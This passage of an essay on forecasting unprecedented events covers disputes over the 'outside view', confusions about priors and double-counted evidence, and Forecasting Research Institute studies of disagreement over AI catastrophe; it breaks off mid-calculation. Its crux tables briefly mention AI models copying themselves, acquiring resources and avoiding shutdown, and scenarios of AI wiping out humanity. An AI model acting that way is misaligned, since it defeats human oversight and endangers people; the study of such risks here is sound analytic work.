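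The most serious charge is that other methods benefit from the reputation reference classes earned with student deadlines, railway budgets and forecasting tournaments. If someone calls a hunch an outside view, listeners may trust it because of results that came from reference classes. Kokotajlo's example is bias correction. The subway planners who added 68% to their estimate took that figure from the overruns of earlier lines. Someone who says "things take longer than people expect, so I'll double it" is correcting for the same optimism, but they chose the doubling by intuition and probably haven't asked whether another bias pushes the other way. Kokotajlo thinks this can be a valid technique and objects only to calling it the outside view.

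The charge is fairer against some items on the list than others. The training that improved forecasts in the Good Judgment Project also covered averaging several estimates and extending trends, so those methods deserve some of the credit, though nobody knows how much. The experiments give much less support to the anti-weirdness heuristic or to priors drawn from raw intuition, and these two matter most for an event without precedent.

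Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve reference classes. This is an impression ("I feel like") rather than a count, and irritating uses of a phrase are probably easier to remember than unremarkable ones. But one commenter said that, in their experience, speakers usually mention the trend or survey they mean, and another had only ever understood the phrase to mean reference classes and trends. Two people could easily sort a few hundred uses from a forum independently, but nobody seems to have done it. If the figure were 60%, the complaint about borrowed standing would still hold, but the case for dropping the phrase entirely would be weaker.

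### The homework and the growth rates

Yudkowsky had made a large part of this argument eleven years earlier, in a 2005 dispute with Hanson. Hanson wanted to use loose reference classes for AI, and Yudkowsky answered that an outside view is something you can look up, by finding out what happened the last dozen times people tried much the same thing.

In June 2008 Hanson took an outside view of what AI might do to the economy. He treated the past as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last. In the figures Yudkowsky quotes in *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* (2010), animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson concluded that the next mode might double the economy every one to two weeks.

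This leaves room for very different estimates. The three transitions sped up growth by factors of about 148, 267 and 57, and dividing 15 years by each gives doubling times of about five, three and fourteen weeks. None of these matches Hanson's one to two weeks, so he must have used somewhat different figures or extended the pattern another way. He may have had good reasons, but a reader can't learn them from the phrase "the outside view".

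Yudkowsky found the argument interesting but didn't accept it, and Hanson's warning alongside it bothered him. Hanson wrote that people keep using the inside view even after hearing that the outside view works better, because details let them show off what they know. He told readers to expect excuses for treating AI as an exception. Yudkowsky took this as advice to stop collecting arguments. He calls such a move a "conversation-halter", an argument that tries to end the debate and implies some penalty for continuing it.

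To show when stopping is reasonable, he imagines a student who planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days before the deadline but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days before it. The student now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. Records of more than a hundred other cases show the same pattern, and asking students to picture the details only made them more optimistic. A forecaster can predict "one day early" and ignore the student's explanation of why this time is different, because the new assignment is like another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

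He then asks how anyone knows that a forecaster should also ignore the details of AI and rely on a handful of growth rates. The only evidence offered is the same set of experiments about homework and Christmas shopping. Forecasting AI from growth rates is also called taking the "outside view", but it has little else in common with the forecasts in those experiments. The experiments don't test whether the history of farming is a better guide to AI than reasoning about how an AI system might improve itself.

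Hanson replied in the comments that this was unfair. He had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and had never claimed that one projection settled the matter. He also thought the two views differ by degree. Outside views tend to use surface features that many people already know to be informative, while inside views use concepts about how a thing works internally and longer chains of inference. He challenged Yudkowsky to defend two such concepts, "intelligence" and "self-improving", by explaining what the concepts leave out and how well other people had done when relying on them. This is a good challenge, because people can also trust a causal argument just because other causal arguments have worked.

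Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually try to end discussions but maintained that the 2008 post had tried to. Another participant pointed out that Hanson could expect a certain kind of evidence to be weak and still be willing to hear it. This seems right about Hanson, who went on arguing for years, but it is less reassuring about people who picked up the phrase from him and didn't keep arguing.

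In the same thread, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether aliens would be dangerous, and appealing to the outside view didn't settle it. Hanson said the obvious outside view was the record of previous contacts. Yudkowsky asked why it wasn't a trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, which would point to extremely peaceful aliens. He concluded that crying "Outside View!" in such a case conceals the possibly flawed thinking behind the choice of reference class.

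### Four things people call a prior

The word "prior" has the same problem. Kokotajlo credits this point to Jia, who commented on his draft, and suggests that anyone who says "on priors" should specify whether the prior comes from intuition, a reference class or a model. Even that may not be enough, because people use the word to mean at least four different things.

Suppose a laboratory claims to have made the first material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and normal pressure. A second laboratory tries to make it and fails.

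| What "prior" means | What the speaker might say | What the listener needs to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A probability before stated evidence | "Before the second lab reported, my prior was 10%" | Which evidence came later? |
| A base rate | "One in ten startling claims in this field held up, so the prior is 10%" | Which claims did you count? |
| The speaker's present overall opinion | "My prior is that it isn't real" | What have you already taken into account? |
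| A burden of proof | "The prior is against it, so convince me" | How much evidence would be enough? |

Only the first use matches the meaning of "prior" in Bayes' rule. A base rate can supply that number, but it doesn't have to. The third use is a posterior, and the fourth isn't a probability.

Mixing the first and third does the most damage. Suppose a physicist starts at 10%, and thinks a failed replication is five times as likely if the claim is false as it is if the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is 1/5, and the odds change as follows:

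$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{1}{45}$$

That is a probability of 1/46, or about 2.2%. At lunch she tells a colleague, "My prior on this is about 2%." He hears a number that comes before the evidence, remembers the failed replication and applies it himself:

$$\frac{1}{45} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{1}{225}$$

He now believes the chance is 1/226, or about 0.4%. They both did the arithmetic correctly and agree on the strength of the evidence, but his estimate is a fifth of hers because it counts the same failed experiment twice. If he gives 0.4% as his prior to someone who has also heard about the replication, that person will count it again and arrive at about 0.09%. Repeatedly counting evidence in favour of a claim would inflate the probability instead.

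Deference has a similar effect. Suppose three physicists who all started at 10% read the same report of a failed experiment, and each now says 2.2%. They share one reason for doubt, so a listener who hears all three should stay at 2.2%. The listener might instead treat their answers as three independent reasons and arrive at 0.09%.

With unprecedented events, the evidence people are most likely to count twice is the lack of a precedent. Davidson's 8% for human-level AI by 2036 already accounts for 64 years of failure to build it. Someone who takes the 8% as a prior and then lowers it because researchers "have been trying since the 1950s" counts those years twice.

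The burden-of-proof meaning causes a different mistake, which is to treat a presumption as a probability. A court presumes that a defendant is innocent, but a juror who took that to mean a zero probability of guilt could never convict, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The presumption is a rule about what to do when the evidence falls short. How strong the evidence must be depends on how harmful a mistake would be, not on how likely the claim is.

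People who confuse the prior with the probability required to accept a claim can count the claim's improbability against it twice. With a prior of 1%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 raises the probability to 50%. If a sceptic insists on 95% because the claim is extraordinary, the required ratio rises to 1,881. The higher threshold makes sense if acting on a false claim would be very harmful, but not if the sceptic's only reason is that the claim is improbable, because the 1% prior already accounts for that.

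### Should people stop using the phrase?

A reviewer commenting under Kokotajlo's essay praises the examples and much of the advice but calls the ban on "outside view" too strong. The reviewer finds the distinction between inside and outside views extremely helpful and says that remembering the outside view often improves their predictions. People also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", but nobody proposes giving those words up. Some items may be on the essay's list because one person said them once. In the forum where the essay appeared, to "taboo" a word originally meant to stop using it for a while to find out what you meant by it. The reviewer would have preferred three milder recommendations: know that the phrase has several meanings, consider saying something more specific, and ask other people what they mean. The reviewer also recalled that saying "taboo the outside view"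 in conversation tended to do harm.

Kokotajlo called the milder version very sensible but stood by his own. He said a shared label would be worth keeping if it picked out a useful category and people agreed on what it meant, and he doubted both. He had heard from people who found the ban helpful, asked the reviewer for examples, and suggested that a poll of the community would be the ideal way to find out whether it had helped or harmed conversations. A poll is the right way to settle this, since he and the reviewer disagree mainly about what happens when people follow the advice.

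Another commenter defends the category itself, arguing that the methods on the outside list all rely on patterns, while those on the inside list rely on mechanisms and causes. Knowing which kind of argument someone is making, in this view, helps a listener understand its purpose. The commenter doesn't take "outside" to mean scientifically proven, and agrees that the label made Hanson's argument from growth modes sound stronger than it was.

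The distinction is real and holds for most of the items in the table. It is hard to apply to intuition, because someone who feels that an event is unlikely often can't tell whether the feeling came from patterns or mechanisms. It also doesn't answer the complaint about borrowed credibility, because an insurer with a million records and someone who remembers two films about robots can both truthfully say they are reasoning from a pattern.

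The longest objection came from a commenter who thinks most public intellectuals use outside views too little. The commenter uses the term for statistical or reference-class reasoning, roughly anything that doesn't depend on deduction or a causal model of the event. Even the anti-weirdness heuristic qualifies, since it puts a claim in the class of weird-sounding claims. The commenter argues that people are often bad at causal reasoning about complicated social events but like it because it is satisfying and shows off their knowledge. If some people now give outside views too much weight, the commenter thinks critics should say so directly, because banning a phrase is "a linguistic solution to a methodological disagreement". A smaller change would be to say "*an* outside view" instead of "*the* outside view", to acknowledge that there are others.

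Kokotajlo replied that he couldn't tell whether he agreed until he knew which methods the commenter meant. There is evidence that people neglect reference classes in some circumstances, but he asked for evidence that they neglect every other method on the list. The commenter answered that one could equally ask for evidence that intellectuals overrate those methods. Neither had any, and they agreed that serious discussions should name the specific method.

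The commenter did give one example of a neglected outside view, and it is useful because it names its cases. Some people had argued that AI systems reached the intelligence of insects at about the time computers reached the power of insect brains, so human-level intelligence should arrive with human-level computing power. The commenter pointed out that others had formed the same impression of earlier machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had reached roughly insect level in the 1970s. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the machines of his own time to insects, and Rodney Brooks built a research programme in the 1990s on going from insect-like robots to human-like ones. If clever people saw insect-level intelligence in much weaker machines, perhaps that impression is just easy to form.

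Someone replied that Bostrom's remark was probably just a joking way of saying "pretty dumb", and that his broader claim, that early AI failed for lack of computing power, looked good in hindsight. The commenter accepted part of this and narrowed the claim to say that the old cases should make people more suspicious of loose comparisons with insects than of careful ones. Three cases make a tiny reference class, and Yudkowsky would call it an analogy. But because the commenter had listed the cases, the critic could dispute a particular one, and the commenter revised the estimate of how much they mattered.

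Yudkowsky worried that a ban would achieve nothing. He predicted that people would keep choosing whichever class gave the answer they wanted, call it "reference class forecasting", and claim the same authority. In response, Kokotajlo added "analogy" to his list of replacement terms, but he thought that saying "reference class" would still help, because it prompts a listener to ask which one and why.

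### The phrase in 2026

People were still arguing about the words five years later. In a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog divided the argument for AI catastrophe into stages and wrote that "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them. In January 2026 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that dividing a scenario into stages is itself a kind of inside view, and that nobody can sensibly switch to "outside view" methods, "whatever that means", while imagining such specific conditions.

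His example is someone who considers each of the next hundred years separately, assuming that humanity has survived superintelligent AI up to then. The person knows nothing in particular about 2093, and 99% feels like a reasonable outside view of the chance of surviving it. Using 99% for every year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century. If 99.9% had felt reasonable instead, the chance would be about 10%. Probably nobody's intuition about 2093 can distinguish 99% from 99.9%, and no reference class supports either figure.

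Harms may be too strict, since a forecaster can sometimes find a base rate for a single stage, as Rasmussen's team did for pipes and valves. But then the forecaster can say what it is. The blogger may have meant that experts disagree about each step, that such arguments often fail, or just that he felt unsure, and these would justify different numbers.

In June 2026, the same ambiguity came up in a discussion of an essay against swapping probabilities of AI doom. One participant complained that the essay treated an outside view as an average of other people's opinions. The participant built outside views from cases, such as what happened when modern humans met Neanderthals and how often the first governments to train standing armies suffered coups. The essay's author admitted being a bit sloppy and said it was important to keep different sources separate so that nobody counts the same evidence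 twice. The participant saw that risk too. If other people's opinions already reflect the Neanderthal case, then averaging them with your own estimate from that case counts it twice.

### A sentence that someone can check

Take a version of the remark that Kokotajlo kept hearing: "A nuclear exchange would be a rare, surprising sort of event, so the prior is low." A listener can't do much with it except agree or disagree. Here is one way to rewrite it:

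> I put the chance of a nuclear exchange between two states next year at about 0.6%. I got that by applying the Jeffreys prior to the 77 years in which at least two states have had nuclear weapons, with no exchange in any of them. Other starting assumptions that seem reasonable to me give between 0.09% and 1.3%. The figure already accounts for the lack of any exchange so far, but not for near misses or the present state of relations between nuclear powers. Another year without an exchange would hardly change it, but I would at least double it if two nuclear states went to war with each other.

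Someone who thinks the Cold War was too different from the present can now object to the 77 years, and someone who prefers another prior can substitute it and see the result. The speaker hasn't yet adjusted for near misses, so a historian who knows about them can. Nobody should lower the figure on the ground that the event has never happened.

A speaker who has no formula and no cases could replace "the prior is low" with "About 1%, but that's a gut feeling. I haven't counted anything, it reflects everything I've read, and when a friend asked me last month I said 3%." A listener would probably give the second version less weight, even though both may describe the same state of mind.

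## What different priors did to the argument over AI catastrophe

People who disagree about AI catastrophe often say that they have different priors. Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute give some idea of how far that is true. In each, people with very different forecasts had weeks or months to work through their reasons together.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters'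 skill would lead both groups to agree on good predictions.

On AI they stayed apart. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In odds, the two figures differ by a factor of about 8:

$$\frac{3/97}{0.38/99.62} \approx 8.1$$

A superforecaster at 0.38% would therefore need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to reach 3%. Three independent clues would be enough if each were twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that wasn't. That isn't a huge amount of evidence, but months of debate changed few people's estimates.

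The tournament collected posteriors, so the medians don't show that the two groups had different priors. Suppose an expert and a superforecaster both start at 0.38%. The expert thinks the arguments for danger are 8 times as likely to look this convincing if AI will cause extinction as if it won't, and ends at 3%. The superforecaster thinks clever people can make almost any disaster look convincing, gives the arguments a likelihood ratio of 1, and stays at 0.38%. The same gap would appear if they agreed about the arguments but started a factor of 8 apart.

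Some of the gap may have little to do with AI. The experts also gave higher chances than the superforecasters to the other extinction risks, including nuclear war, though the difference was largest for AI. People in the institute's public survey gave very different answers in odds than in percentages, so a factor of 8 between two small percentages may partly reflect how people use such numbers.

Waiting for the outcome won't help much either. If AI hasn't caused extinction by 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' median forecast over the experts' by a likelihood ratio of only 99.62/97, or about 1.03.

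### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried a more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, as does *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), an article in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

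The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament. It also recruited 11 "concerned" people, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom it expected to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them. The two groups were therefore much further apart than typical experts and superforecasters.

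The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
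| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The likelihood ratio separating the medians fell from about 330 to about 210. Little of even this small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments had begun to take AI more seriously, at a time when GPT-4 had just come out and was widely covered in the news. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose, which is closer to the subject of priors.

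Rosenberg and colleagues first tested whether the two sides disagreed because they hadn't understood each other. After the tournament, the blogger Scott Alexander had suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months alongside a dozen other questions. This time the sceptics read background material and questioned specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. People from opposite sides also talked in pairs on video calls, usually with a moderator.

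By the end, each side could list the other's main arguments about as well as the other side could. The study's summary calls this moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem, while its conclusion calls it strong evidence. "Moderate" seems right, because someone can recite an argument without seeing why anyone finds it persuasive, and a few participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them.

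### What could change their minds by 2030

The two sides may have expected different things to happen in the next few years, in which case events would bring them together. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers might change somebody's forecast, and selected 33 for quick forecasts. Participants estimated how likely each event was by 2030 and how likely they would think a catastrophe was if that event happened. The table gives the median answers for five of the cruxes. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

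| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Forecast of catastrophe if it does: concerned | Forecast of catastrophe if it does: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
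| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |

The first question did the most to narrow the disagreement. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report those three abilities. If that happened, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. To get from 0.1% to 25%, a sceptic would need about two and a half independent findings of that strength.

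A low forecast also limits how much anyone can expect to change it. If $U$ is the catastrophe and $C$ is the event, a consistent forecaster must satisfy

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

A sceptic who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. So sceptics who said that almost nothing before 2030 was likely to persuade them were partly just being consistent.

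Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the METR question should narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants, under the aliases Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%. If testers report the abilities, Blake rises to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30.3. If they don't, Blake stays at about 0.2% and Yael falls to 19.4%, narrowing it to 19.2 points. Blake gives such a report a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%, which the method combines into 22%. On average, the gap shrinks to about 21.7 points. The study gives a slightly larger reduction of about 5%, or 1.2 points, because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

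Neither of them can expect their own forecast to fall on average, or they would lower it now. The gap shrinks because the combined 22% is below Yael's 31.5%, so the reassuring outcome is more likely than Yael thinks. The two sides would therefore converge mostly through the concerned side worrying less when nothing happened.

The forecasts behind this calculation are shaky. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on a question about AI killing growing numbers of people in two separate incidents, their median forecast of the chance of catastrophe after such incidents was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, below their starting forecast. Some also said in advance that particular policies wouldn't change their minds much, then changed their minds because of policy. The study didn't measure what participants would think if several of the events happened together,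 so the 5% applies to one question, not to everything that might happen by 2030.

### Same finding, opposite lessons

The answers to the METR question also show that priors weren't the only source of disagreement. Gus, a sceptic, would raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.5% to 5% if testers reported the three abilities, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favour of catastrophe. Ume, a concerned participant, would lower it from 60% to 3%, a ratio of nearly 50 against. They would therefore have disagreed after the report even if they had started from the same prior. Ume thought nobody sensible would give a dangerous system the chance to demonstrate such abilities, so a successful demonstration would probably mean that the system was aligned and cooperating with the testers. Gus thought it would mean that people were building systems they could hardly control.

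Participants were similarly split over how catastrophe would become more or less likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said such growth would make it more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Vincent, who was concerned about AI, thought such growth would be a sign of very powerful AI, and would then put the probability of catastrophe at 60%. Stella was also concerned but would put it at only 1%, because she thought people would have to be controlling the AI for its output to count.

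The two groups also disagreed about whose opinions counted as evidence. The sceptics' most informative question for 2030 was whether superforecasters would become more worried, while the concerned group's was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast at all if the alignment researchers changed their views. Gus said the researchers already seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them later, and it would depend on why they had changed their minds.

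### Similar worries on different dates

Although their headline forecasts differed, both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave it a median chance of 90% and the concerned group 88%.

If we assume that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, dividing the final forecasts by these figures puts the chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives at roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about what would happen after powerful AI arrived.

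Another survey asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in well-being to a very low level.

| Median chance of a bad outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The figures for each period don't add up to the totals because each is a separate median. The concerned group expected the danger to come this century, while the sceptics spread it over a thousand years. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

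The sceptics expected such a late date because they thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

Some of the agreement over 1,000 years comes from asking about milder outcomes. The median sceptic gave a 4% chance of a large fall in well-being by 2100 because people misused AI, and the median concerned participant gave 2%. But for AI deliberately wiping out humanity by 2100, the median was 0.02% among sceptics and 12% in the concerned group. The sceptics also gave a 1% chance of AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, against the concerned group's 32%, so the disagreement wasn't mainly about whether a few people would survive.

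### Two starting points

By the end, many of the arguments were no longer specifically about AI. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

The sceptics started out thinking it unlikely that AI would wipe out humanity within a lifetime. Humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and live almost everywhere, and societies usually change slowly. People have often predicted that a new technology would cause a disaster, as with the Y2K computer bug. Blake also suspected that the question was biased, because the time until 2100 is tiny on a geological scale and happens to end at about the same time as a present-day lifetime.

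The concerned group thought the extraordinary claim was that humans would stay safe alongside something much more capable than they are. Humans have never lived alongside such a thing, so their survival through earlier centuries is little evidence of how they would fare. The closest precedent is the arrival of humans, after which many large animals went extinct.

Wesley, a concerned participant, tried to explain this to Blake on one of the calls. Wesley agreed that it would take something extraordinary to knock humanity off course, and didn't start by assuming a high risk in every century. Wesley then asked whether Blake would still forecast from humanity's long record of survival if aliens far cleverer than humans arrived and preferred a different atmosphere. If Blake would, they disagreed about how hard humans are to kill, and otherwise they disagreed about whether AI was like the aliens.

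Blake wouldn't rule out either possibility but stressed that the world is complicated and that events are unlikely to follow anyone's theory. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" If nobody can predict what will happen, there may be as many unforeseen ways to die as to survive. Blake could have answered that people have had millennia of practice at responding to threats, so the outcomes of unforeseen events aren't random. At the end of the call, the moderator suggested that the two had different defaults, one expecting things to turn out fine and the other badly.

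Another concerned participant, Teshi, described how these defaults affect the arithmetic. If each event has a 50% chance, the risk of extinction is about 3% when extinction requires five things to go wrong, but about 97% when survival requires five things to go right. A forecaster has to decide which outcome requires several things to happen before multiplying the probabilities.

### What they could count

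Both starting points rest partly on counts. If humans have survived 3,000 centuries, Laplace's rule puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1 in 3,002, or about 0.03%. The concerned group can use the 50% extinction rate for megafauna. Only survivors can make the first count, and the second depends on which clever species it includes.

The judgement lies in deciding which count applies to a century with powerful AI. If $w$ is the chance that AI creates a new situation like the arrival of a rival species, $r$ the risk of extinction in that situation and $b$ the risk in an ordinary century, the total is

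$$P = w\,r + (1 - w)\,b$$

With $b$ at 0.03% and $r$ at 50%, the superforecasters' 0.38% corresponds to a $w$ of 0.7%, the AI experts' 3% to a $w$ of 6%, and a forecast of 20% to a $w$ of 40%. Even setting the historical figure $b$ to zero would hardly change the higher forecasts.

A sceptic doesn't have to set $w$ that low, because $r$ is also a judgement. Gus thought that a superintelligent AI had a 15% chance of wanding humanity extinct. Extinction might also require the AI to become capable of killing everyone, do so before 2100 and overcome people's attempts to stop it. If each of these steps has a 20% chance, the overall probability is 0.12%, the same as the sceptics' final median. This reasoning doesn't seem absurd, but the three 20% figures are invented, and the steps are probably linked, since an AI that could kill everyone would also be better at overcoming resistance. Raising each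 figure to 60% gives 3.2%.

In the final survey, Wesley fairly pointed out that different reference classes suggest different priors, which should cast doubt on very confident starting points. This applies most strongly to the sceptic who began at 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. No count of human centuries could support that number, and an argument about how AI works could support it only if its author was almost certain that the argument contained no mistake. Very high forecasts are also hard to defend, because a forecaster who gives even a modest weight to the sceptics' default can't be nearly certain of catastrophe.

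Rosenberg and colleagues thought that the groups had started with different priors and got little new evidence from talking to each other. They took the lack of movement in the forecasts as a sign that the disagreement went beyond facts about AI. That is plausible, but whatever the source of the disagreement, people have no reason to change a forecast when they hear an argument they already know. People who distrust long theoretical arguments will also give them likelihood ratios near 1, which is different from having a low prior. To measure priors and likelihood ratios separately, a researcher would have to ask people for a forecast that ignores the arguments about AI, then ask how strongly each argument counts. After years of hearing about the subject, probably few people could give the first forecast honestly.

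### How the short-range AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
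|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

For the Olympiad, the superforecasters had expected gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

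These results favour the experts' view of AI progress, with a likelihood ratio between two and four on each question. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but this counts much of the same evidence repeatedly, because a single surge in the ability of language models probably explains most of the results. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally about the pace of AI should now lean towards the experts, though by much less than 65 to 1.

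Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts also expected faster change in AI than the superforecasters did, and there they were closer to the truth.

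Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. This partly supports the sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly. But the Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities. Such questions suit the simple rules and can't show how well they handle sudden change.

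### What the misses say about catastrophe

The chance of catastrophe depends on whether powerful AI arrives and on what follows if it does. The four AI results are mainly evidence about whether it arrives, so people who were wrong about AI's mathematics scores are not necessarily wrong about extinction. The sceptics in the 2023 study already thought powerful AI by 2100 was 90% likely. Raising that to 100% and changing nothing else would move their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

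The misses matter more to someone whose low forecast depends on slow change. Suppose a sceptic in the 2023 survey decided that everything would happen a century earlier. The 12% they gave to bad outcomes between 2100 and 2200 would move into this century, raising its total from 7.6% to nearly 20%. The total might rise further because people would have less time to prepare. A sceptic who relies instead on the difficulty of killing everyone, or on AI having no reason to try, has much less reason to revise their forecast because of a mathematics competition.

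The review also found almost no relationship between each person's short-term accuracy and their forecasts of long-term risk. That removes one reason for deferring to either side, but it is weak evidence about who is right, because most of the 38 questions weren't about AI and none tested what powerful AI would do.

The next large set of questions ends in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. A sceptic could accept that the technology exists and still expect people to control it.

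## Whether an unprecedented event should be given a single probability

Governments may have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone knows whether the sceptics or the concerned group were right. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology that governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI when making these decisions, because nobody can justify any particular number. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic activity or in private decisions. But they think a government that restricts what people can do, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't qualify.

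### The case against using a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to persuade a doubter in three ways, two of which are counting past cases and calculating from a theory. They see no reference class of past cases for extinction by AI. Astronomers partly rely on theory for asteroids, but no theory of AI is good enough for a similar calculation. Some people have estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates rest on much shakier assumptions than the asteroid models do and leave out whether people would lose control of the AI.

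That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the 2022 tournament, where a fairly high forecast from an AI expert was at least 100 times as large as a fairly low one from a superforecaster. The written explanations contained few quantitative models and a lot of speculation, such as a scenario in which an AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone.

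A forecaster's good record might justify trusting a number they can't explain, but their skill may not carry over to a different kind of question. Few people would believe someone who had called many elections correctly and then announced that aliens would land within a year. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a related point about when human-level AI will arrive in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report. Nobody has a record on that question, because human-level AI hasn't arrived yet. They cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

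Organisers can avoid the long wait for an outcome by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts, as the 2022 tournament did. On questions about Covid policies, this worked about as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that with so little evidence about AI, people will just start from the last published median and adjust it slightly.

### Two forecasters and a hundred million questions

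Very small probabilities cause a further problem, which AI as Normal Technology illustrates with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Each forecasts a different set of events, whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters know these chances exactly. F always states the true chance. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

F is the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor work out how many forecasts it would take to have a 95% chance that F outscores G. They start with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. G loses points only on the 1% of events with a true chance below 1%, and loses very few even there. If $\epsilon$ is the lowest probability G will state, F's average advantage per forecast works out as roughly

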